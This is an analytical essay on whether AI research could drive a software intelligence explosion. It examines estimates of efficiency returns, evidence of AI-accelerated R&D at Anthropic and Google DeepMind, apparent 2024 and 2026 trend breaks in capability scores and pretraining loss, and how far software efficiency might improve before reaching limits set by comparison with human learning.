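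- Leaving out the MIT figure raises the returns to 1.26. There is a good reason to keep it, though, because gains that appear only in ever larger training runs would not be available with hardware fixed.
- Counting computation for experiments as part of research effort raises g_R to about 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.80.
- Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise the returns to more than 4.

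The data also cover different periods. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while the pretraining data start in 2012 and the staff data in late 2022.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on METR's software and research tasks. To convert this into a share of research automated, he needs to know how much research work lies in tasks of each length. Using METR's records of how long skilled people took on tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computation. His resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

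This number looks well above 1, but it rests on little evidence. The 60% comes from 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours, and much research takes far longer. Including tasks that took at least one hour lowers the 60% to about 30%, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Anthropic has sorted its model development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one. Those ratings would be a much more direct measure, but the company has published only totals.

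To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of values for the six inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

He does not call the 49% a probability of an explosion because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, not to reflect how likely each value is. The data are also too noisy for a precise probability, and they describe a period in which humans did nearly all the research. A more robust result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. This comparison does not depend on whether either number exceeds 1, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck even if both estimates are somewhat off.

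### Which unknown matters most

A sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. Tadepalli scores each draw 1 if it produces an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. Since 49% of the draws score 1, the variance of the scores is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. He then calculates how much of this variance would remain, on average, if one input were known exactly and the others stayed uncertain.

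Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance, and learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how the efficiency rate combines with the other inputs, because whether a given rate is enough for an explosion depends on how fast research effort has been growing. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

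These percentages depend on the ranges he chose. His range for efficiency growth is equivalent to 1.5x to 7.5x a year, much narrower than the 2x to 50x that Ho gives in Epoch AI's review. A wider range would probably make efficiency account for even more of the uncertainty. The estimate of returns also depends on the level of efficiency growth. Ho's best guess of 10x a year, divided by the same growth in staff, would give returns of 2.7, although his figure is for training models rather than the cost of running them.

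Better measurement of past efficiency is therefore unusually valuable. It would narrow the estimate of the current trend and help show whether the trend could start to accelerate by itself. It would not fully settle the second question, because r could change as researchers use up the easier ideas.

### Limited experiments and slow training runs

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli considers this one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion, but his model includes only the computation used to run the AI researchers, not their experiments. On a fixed number of chips, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

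Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative. A threefold efficiency gain allows three times as many experiments if researchers can keep learning from models of the same quality, but no additional ones if each experiment has to use a fixed share of the computation in a leading training run. Scale-dependent innovations support the objection for at least some discoveries, because a small test can miss a gain that appears only in a large run.

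Economic data have not resolved this disagreement. Tadepalli reports 2025 estimates by Whitfill and Wu of how easily research labour can replace computation. An elasticity of substitution above 1 would mean that abundant labour can make up for scarce computation, while zero would mean that research needs the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research computation, but one indistinguishable from zero when they counted only experiments at the scale of leading models. The estimates conflict because of the same disagreement about how large experiments need to be.

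AI systems might also get around the shortage by choosing experiments better than any human researcher could. Some forecasts rely heavily on this possibility. Tadepalli's model treats better judgement only as an efficiency gain on the task of choosing experiments, so it may underestimate how much better judgement would help.

Training time is a separate obstacle, because each new generation of models takes months to train and the AI researchers can't benefit from a successor until it is ready. Forethought replies that efficiency gains can also shorten training. If methods become four times as efficient, a developer can halve the length of the training run and still have twice the effective compute. The new model improves less than it would have with a full-length run, but it arrives sooner. Some improvements, such as better fine-tuning or better tools around the model, need no new pretraining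 run.

Eth and Davidson accept that both obstacles would slow progress but argue that neither has to stop an explosion. Their argument is more convincing for training time, because any efficiency gain can shorten a run. Using less compute per experiment helps only if small experiments remain informative, and the MIT findings give some reason to doubt that they do.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

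Laboratories already use AI for much of their research, so their progress should show some effect. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff, who took no payment, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

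METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the index gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that including models from all developers gave only 1.4. This may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Unreleased models also affect the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new figure with an earlier one of about 1.7 that did not include the latest internal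 models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The published data support an acceleration at Anthropic, but the claim that AI caused most of it rests on the assessors' judgement. Their judgement is more credible because they do not seem to have been seeking this result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up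 of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

The company's public statements were more cautious. In August, it estimated that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the August document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference matters because a doubling due to AI is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy.

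Counts of finished work are less useful. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

### From faster progress to faster research

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the supply of research labour. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

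She starts from effective compute. If physical compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speed-up must come from efficiency, so efficiency's growth rate must more than double. She estimates that it rises by a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

Finding better methods takes computation for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, efficiency growth rises with the square root of labour, so making growth 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

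Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for months takes still more labour. Cotra therefore estimates perhaps 10x, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x from internal models. The agreement is limited evidence for either figure, because people can easily overrate how much a tool helps them and the calculation depends on an assumed balance between labour and computation. If labour accounted for two thirds of the research input instead of half, the second step would give about 3x to 5x.

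By the same reasoning, if efficiency at Anthropic had been improving 3x a year, an exponential growth rate 2.5 to 3 times as high would mean 16x to 27x a year. This assumes that scores on the index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that the index measures new models as reliably as old ones.

Even so, a doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. Anthropic's computation and staff were growing throughout, whereas an explosion has to continue without growth in either. A single large increase in research labour would also speed up progress for a while at any value of r. On Cotra's assumptions, labour that became ten times as productive and stayed there would roughly triple the growth rate of efficiency at first, but growth would then drift back toward its old rate as ideas became harder to find. Further acceleration requires AI to keep adding labour. Lorica notes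 that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. To test r, however, a laboratory would need to stop adding chips and people and see whether progress still sped up.

### Google DeepMind's conflicting accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. According to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), AI agents wrote most of the production code and fixed bugs, but people still reviewed changes before submission.

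In an interview on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Six weeks of rapid progress might explain part of the change, but it can't explain all of it. According to 凤凰网, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had already said in mid-October that the company's AI development was accelerating and that its models were starting to help build the next ones.

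A better explanation is that AI can do much of the work without speeding up progress much. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling research labour would make efficiency growth only 1.4 times as fast. If efficiency accounts for half of the growth in effective compute, total progress would speed up by about 20%. Google could easily miss a change that small in a trend based on a few models, even though its engineers would notice at once that AI was doing half of their work.

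Neither executive gave a figure, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is therefore better evidence of Google's pace of progress than the interview is. The report is also compatible with METR's findings, since the two companies may differ in how much of their research AI does and how much it helps.

For a five-year projection, how much AI helps researchers may matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. In the earlier illustration, slower growth in computation cut efficiency gains from 3x to 2.2x a year. AI could prevent that drop by making each researcher about 41% more productive every year, or 5.7 times as productive after five years. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic has already had a larger gain than that.

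## Whether the trend sped up in 2024 and 2026

AI progress has had two apparent trend breaks in recent years, one in capability scores in 2024 and one in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. A trend break is hard to recognise while it is happening, because a few unusually good models could be the start of a faster trend or just a lucky run. Forecasters risk extrapolating luck if they react too quickly and using an outdated rate if they wait too long. Neither series measures efficiency directly, so they also have to work out how much of each change came from better methods.

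### The 2024 acceleration in capability scores

Adding a bend to a line almost always improves its fit to past data, even if the bend only follows noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. It uses four measures of progress: the general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a test of how well models write machine learning code.

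The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. A third used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models. (OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.) The other five were smooth curves that bend upward. The most extreme was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t0 − t), which reaches infinity at the date t0.

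For ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models and recorded the errors. They then added the next model to the data, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until they reached the end of the data. They compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after the last model in the fit. They also left out parts of the data in turn, to see whether the best curve came out ahead only because of one or two models.

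Fitting a separate line to reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line for all models predicted best.

The evidence that the trend accelerated is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, and Epoch AI concludes that the data can't determine a precise growth rate. The curves imply very different futures, since a steeper straight line continues at a steady pace while a hyperbola rises toward infinity within a few years. The choice of curves also involved hindsight, which testing on unseen data can't remove. The researchers knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, but a forecaster in June 2024 would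 have had no reason to fit a separate line to them.

WeirdML may be an exception because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not trained their models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

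Simpler fits with a single break give different dates and sizes. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The April date may be five months before o1-preview only because of how the fit works. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before a sudden improvement in order to fit it. The slope before the break is also less certain than the slope after it. The ECI range for GPT-3.5 is 104 to 122 points, compared with 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro.

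The industry's best score can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of notes, separates the ECI scores by laboratory. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Anthropic's models had started from a slightly faster rate of improvement, so after their speed-up they caught up with OpenAI's. On this reading, both companies had the same one-time gain from training reasoning models on a large scale, but Anthropic had it later.

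That explanation competes with METR's view that AI-assisted research probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is right, but they do rule out two successive doublings that made the industry's pace four times the original, because each company has doubled its pace only once.

Even if capability did accelerate, efficiency may not have. In the same months of 2024, developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation for each answer. Some of the faster progress therefore came from extra computation that estimates based on pretraining leave out.

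### The fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026

Pretraining loss seems to be a cleaner test because it does not depend on reinforcement learning or on how long a model reasons. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on November 22, 2026, and two days later Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to them, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

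According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the METR analysis now puts the size of the break at about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The later trend line covers less than a year, so it is based on only a few models.

Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. Part of the recent fall therefore only returned loss to a level that OpenAI had already reached. A line through the lowest loss reached by each date would drop earlier and break less sharply than a line through every model.

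### Why a fall in loss is not an efficiency gain

A lower loss means that effective compute has risen, but tripling efficiency lowers the loss by the same amount as tripling the training compute. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model, which OpenAI has not published. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data as evidence that pretraining is still improving, but would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

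Even the growth of effective compute is uncertain, because outsiders do not know how much of the loss is irreducible. Suppose the removable part was 0.5 in early 2026 and b, the exponent in the scaling law, is 0.15. Reducing the loss by 0.022 over a year would take 1.35 times as much effective compute, and reducing it by 0.156 would take about 12 times as much. If the removable part was 1.0, the same reductions would take only 1.16 and 3.1 times as much.

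A 12-fold rise might combine a training run four times as large with the usual threefold efficiency gain, or it might come mostly from new methods. If the removable loss is 1.0, a 3.1-fold rise would require no acceleration in efficiency, as long as the training run stayed the same size.

The flat years are just as ambiguous, because loss can stay flat while methods improve. If efficiency was tripling every year while effective compute rose only 1.35-fold, the physical computation used in pretraining must have fallen by more than half each year. OpenAI may have used better methods to make its models cheaper instead of making them better predictors.

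### Rival explanations for the break

The main explanations for OpenAI's break lead to different predictions, which future data could test.

| Explanation | Loss at a given amount of training computation | Later OpenAI models | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Keeps improving faster than before | Fast progress continues or speeds up | Speed up too, if AI does much of their research |
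| Delayed improvements arriving together | Improves suddenly, then at the old rate | Progress slows when the backlog runs out | No reason to speed up at the same time |
| Larger training runs | Improves at the old rate | Progress slows when runs stop growing so fast | Speed up only if their runs grow faster |
| Measurement artefact | Improves faster on OpenAI's test text only | No break on other texts | No break on their own texts |

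Delayed improvements and larger runs fit the timing well, and gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that they should be the default explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have followed five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its problems, applied its accumulated research and then trained a larger model on chips it already had.

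Epoch AI had explained the earlier delay similarly. It argued that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because new post-training methods offered quicker gains, and applying them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken longer. It expected the next flagship model to use more computation again. Our World in Data's record estimate for GPT-6 Astra fits that forecast.

AI-assisted research could also have contributed, since coding agents were improving rapidly at the time. But a model released in February 2026 relies on methods that researchers developed months earlier, with weaker agents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's contributions. If so, much of AI's effect on pretraining is still to come, and the 2026 break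 would be weak evidence for the size of that effect.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but every model is tested on the same text, so an unusual passage affects all of them in a similar way. A small test set is more likely to scatter the scores than to make them fall steadily from one model to the next.

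OpenAI also may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same file into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good predictor would have an 11% higher loss per token. That would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early line too flat, which would exaggerate the ratio between the two slopes. It would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

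The training data could matter more. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so a model trained on a larger share of code could improve on it without getting better at predicting other text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of methods and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they considered loss on a fixed text an unfair comparison and avoided the problem by using ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

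Patel and Han found that at 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44x, or 1.9x a year. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, which have more spare capacity. But better data accounted for so much of the progress they measured that a change in OpenAI's data could plausibly explain some of the break.

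A backlog of improvements and larger runs together are the simplest explanation, because they fit the dates and do not require research to have become several times faster. OpenAI could test this explanation by publishing the training computation for its 13 models and their losses on text other than code.

### Why other indices show no break

The test scores of OpenAI's models did not start rising faster on either ECI or the METR Capability Index (MCI), which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used to track public models. They should have if the models had suddenly become much better in general.

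In a December 5 research note, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest a reason. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in both how well they predict text and how well they use many output tokens, for example to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores can rise while loss stays flat. The balance between the two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

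This explains well how ECI scores rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 152 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 with almost no change in loss. It explains 2026 less easily, because for the index to keep rising at its old pace while loss fell much faster, progress in using output tokens must have slowed at about the same time. That is plausible if a company moves people and chips from one kind of research to the other, but METR presents the idea only as a hypothesis, in a note, and it reviews notes less thoroughly than reports. One test would be to limit every model to the same short answer length. If the hypothesis is right, scores should then show a break in 2026 like the one in loss.

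Kaplan makes a similar point about training. According to Techkoll, he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly improved Anthropic's models on measures such as ECI while hardly changing their loss. The gains that loss misses can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

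GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and about 24 points apart on ECI, so those 22 points correspond to roughly 0.95 units. Almost none of that gain would show up in loss, but matching it through pretraining alone would take about 300 times as much computation, using the average k of 0.168. The estimates of k for single model families give anything from about 100 to 3,000 times.

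### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026. In an update to the METR analysis, Cotra and Denain found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so the two curves can't be compared point by point.

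A milder break in Anthropic's trend is consistent with OpenAI partly catching up after two slow years. Both companies may also share a smaller acceleration, which OpenAI's catching up would not explain.

The curves lack information about computation that Kaplan provides. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Like his colleague McCandlish, he puts most of the 2026 Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, and he adds that some of these advanced the frontier. He still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with his other statements if researchers need it mainly for experiments.

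These statements conflict with Mertens and colleagues' finding that computation accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That finding relies on outside estimates of computation. If those estimates are too high for the newest models, outsiders attribute to computation some gains that came from better methods.

Kaplan's figures come from inside Anthropic, so they are better evidence about the company than outside guesses. But they do not give an efficiency rate, which would require the training compute for each model on the curve. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would still allow training runs to grow from 2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a 4.5-fold increase.

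### How the fitting window changes a projection

Forecasters can get very different rates from the same series depending on the start date they choose. METR originally estimated, using models since 2019, that the time horizon doubled every seven months. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points to support this. The post *METR Time Horizons* reports that a later update, fitted to models from 2024 and 2025, gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The table adds the 131-day doubling time since 2023 that Tadepalli used and extends each rate for three years.

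| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 7 months | about 35x |
| Since 2023 | 4.3 months | about 330x |
| Since 2024 | 3.5 months | about 1,250x |

A short window shows a real change sooner but gives a noisier estimate. Suppose the last two years of a ten-year efficiency record look faster, and assume the random-walk model with K = 0.3. The last two years give a better estimate of the current rate than the whole record does if the true rate has risen from 3x to at least 3.8x a year. For a smaller rise, the whole record is better. But a difference of that size between the first eight years and the last two is only one standard error, so chance would produce one at least as large, up or down, about a third of the time. Choosing the break date that makes the change look biggest further raises the risk of a false alarm.

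The choice of models can affect a forecast as much as the choice of dates. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots Anthropic's capability scores with different subsets of models. The data fit quite well with a jump when the company introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's fit without a jump had given a slope 1.9 times as steep. The jump is a one-time gain, so extrapolating a slope that includes it would count it again every year.

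The shape of the projected line matters most for loss. Suppose the removable loss is 0.5 and b = 0.15. If loss kept falling at OpenAI's rate of 0.156 a year, two years of progress would take about 680 times as much effective compute, compared with less than twice as much at the pre-2026 slope. At OpenAI's rate, loss would reach its irreducible level after 3.2 years, which no finite amount of compute can achieve under the scaling law. If effective compute instead kept growing at its first-year rate of 12x a year, loss would never reach that level, and effective compute would be about 150 times as high after two years.

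A forecaster should convert loss into effective compute before extrapolating the trend, subtract the growth in physical computation where possible, and project efficiency from what remains. Until OpenAI publishes how much computation its models used, the results since February 2026 are a good reason to raise the upper end of an efficiency forecast. The central estimate should still come from the longer record, because the recent results cover too few months and have too many possible causes.

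## How far efficiency could improve before reaching a limit

Researchers estimate the limits of efficiency using evidence other than the past trend. For software, they compare AI training with human learning, and for chips, they use the minimum energy needed to erase information. Both methods suggest that efficiency could improve by many orders of magnitude, though most of the software figure is guesswork.

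### Why past data may not reveal the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data are a poor guide to the ceiling of an S-curve, or sigmoid. They describe growth with one equation:

dy/dt = k · H(y) · y

Here y is the level reached so far and k is the initial growth rate. H is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, L. Early data give a good estimate of k but may contain almost no information about H, which determines the ceiling.

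Suppose efficiency y grows at a proportional rate of kH, where k is the rate without a ceiling and H is the fraction of that rate left when the ceiling is L. On a logistic curve, a common sigmoid, H = 1 − y/L. If efficiency is 1 today and triples every year, so that k is ln 3, a ceiling of 10,000 would currently slow growth by only 0.01%. On a Gompertz curve, H = 1 − ln y/ln L, so growth slows a little each time efficiency doubles, however far away the ceiling is.

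| Curve | Ceiling | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | none | 243x | about 59,000x |
| Logistic | 10^12 | 243x | about 59,000x |
| Logistic | 10^4 | 237x | about 8,600x |
| Gompertz | 10^12 | 146x | about 8,600x |
| Gompertz | 10^4 | 63x | about 610x |

If efficiency follows a logistic curve, the choice of ceiling hardly affects the five-year forecast but changes the ten-year forecast by a factor of seven. On a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 10^4, even the five-year gain is about a quarter of what a steady exponential would give.

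Past data can rule out some of these curves. If efficiency were on the Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 10^4, it would have been growing about 37x a year a decade ago and would have risen about 1.5 billion-fold since then. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of only 22,000x from 2014 to 2023, and a slowdown from 37x to 3x a year should be visible even in data as noisy as theirs. With a ceiling of 10^12, growth a decade ago would have been about 5x a year, which present data can't distinguish from 3x. Both logistic curves imply growth of 3x a year throughout the decade, so no measurement of that period could distinguish a ceiling of 10^4 from one of 10^12.

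Sandberg and colleagues also construct sigmoids that nobody could tell apart in advance, even with perfect data. In one family, growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling, then slows. If efficiency tripled every year and the ceiling were 10,000 times the starting level, forecasters would see no sign of a limit for 7.8 years, and a year later efficiency would be at 90% of the ceiling. A logistic curve gives slightly more warning. By the time efficiency reaches a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed from 3x to 2.7x a year, and half the ceiling is only two years away.

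Fitting a sigmoid to early data gives an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate depends largely on the choice of curve. Sandberg and colleagues observe that such fits tend to put the slowdown close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. If AI efficiency kept growing 3x a year, it would reach that ceiling in less than eight months. They suggest treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound in most cases. Forecasts of world oil production show the same bias. Writers have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak since the 1950s, while production kept rising.

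Outside knowledge about a trend helps in estimating its ceiling. In a simulation, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in its first half, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. Their average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. However, they had already assumed that the ceiling was between 0 and 2. Nobody can narrow down the ceiling for AI efficiency that far, so a forecaster needs evidence about the ceiling itself.

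### An estimate based on human learning

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Software here means everything except computing hardware, including training data and techniques applied after pretraining. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note. The calculation has four steps:

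1. The human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second, and thirty years last about 10^9 seconds. A person's lifetime learning therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.
2. If GPT-6 improved on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-2, training it would take about 10^29 FLOP.
3. If each of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6's training would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.
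4. Human learning is not the limit either. Better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15. The midpoint is 12.

The range in the last step comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They list seven ways to improve on human learning and guess a range for each.

| Improvement on human learning | Efficiency gain |
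|---|---|
| Far more experience relative to the size of the network | 10x to 100,000x |
| Studying only relevant material, all day | 3x to 10x |
| Better-prepared material | 3x to 300x |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3x to 100x |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3x to 10x |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3x to 30x |
| Faster communication between copies | 3x to 10x |

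These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap.

The first and largest factor comes from applying the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, to the brain. The brain has around 10^14 synapses, the connections that correspond to parameters, but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, assuming one a second. By that rule, the brain is much too large for the amount of data it receives, presumably because people don't live long enough to learn more. A smaller network trained on more data could match it with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a very different law. One piece of data a second is also a rough guess, and a higher figure would reduce the gain.

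The biological constraints are easier to accept. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and a synapse can adjust itself only in response to what happens nearby, whereas a computer can adjust every parameter in a network according to its effect on the final output. The range of 3x to 100x for the gain from avoiding these constraints is a guess.

### Testing the assumptions

Training runs so far have been much smaller than the 10^29 FLOP assumed in the second step. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-6 Astra used 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about a hundredth of that. This would put its training 3 orders of magnitude behind human learning instead of 5, and reduce the total room for improvement to between 7 and 13 orders of magnitude.

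Kaplan says that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. The company's chief architect clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on that post pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, efficiency could improve by 2 orders of magnitude before matching the brain, and by 6 to 12 in total, with a midpoint of 9.

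These smaller gaps assume that the models are as capable as Forethought expected GPT-6 to be. If they are, developers have reached that level with less computation and so have already used up some of the room for improvement. If the models still learn or reason worse than a human expert in important ways, the efficiency gap to the brain is wider than the difference in computation. The brain's speed is also uncertain. If it were 10^14 FLOP a second instead of 10^15, AI training would have another order of magnitude to gain before it matched the brain's efficiency.

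Another objection is that a newborn's brain may already be partly trained. The sceptical essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* drew replies that the brain proves far more efficient learning is possible. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, answered that evolution may have pretrained the brain, so that learning during life is more like fine-tuning an AI model. If so, the figure of 10^24 FLOP omits most of the training.

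Evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, though. Davidson and Houlden point out that the human genome holds at most about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, which is far too little to specify 10^14 synapses individually. Evolution could still have passed on an excellent learning algorithm that took an enormous search to find. That would make the algorithm hard to discover, but it wouldn't lower the limit on efficiency, which depends on what the best method can do once found.

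### Gains at an old level and gains at the frontier

Davidson and Houlden's range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude refers to gains in what a fixed amount of training computation can achieve, which differ from the gains researchers usually measure. At the top of the range, a new method would produce a system that the older method could match only with 10^10 times as much computation.

Most published estimates instead concern how far the computation needed for a fixed level of performance can fall. These gains must run out sooner, because learning anything takes some computation. A reduction of 10 orders of magnitude from 10^24 FLOP would leave 10^14 FLOP, which the brain performs in a tenth of a second. It is hard to believe that any method could teach a system everything a human expert knows with so little computation. Even a reduction of 4 orders of magnitude, to 10^20 FLOP, would mean doing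 it with about 28 hours of the brain's computation.

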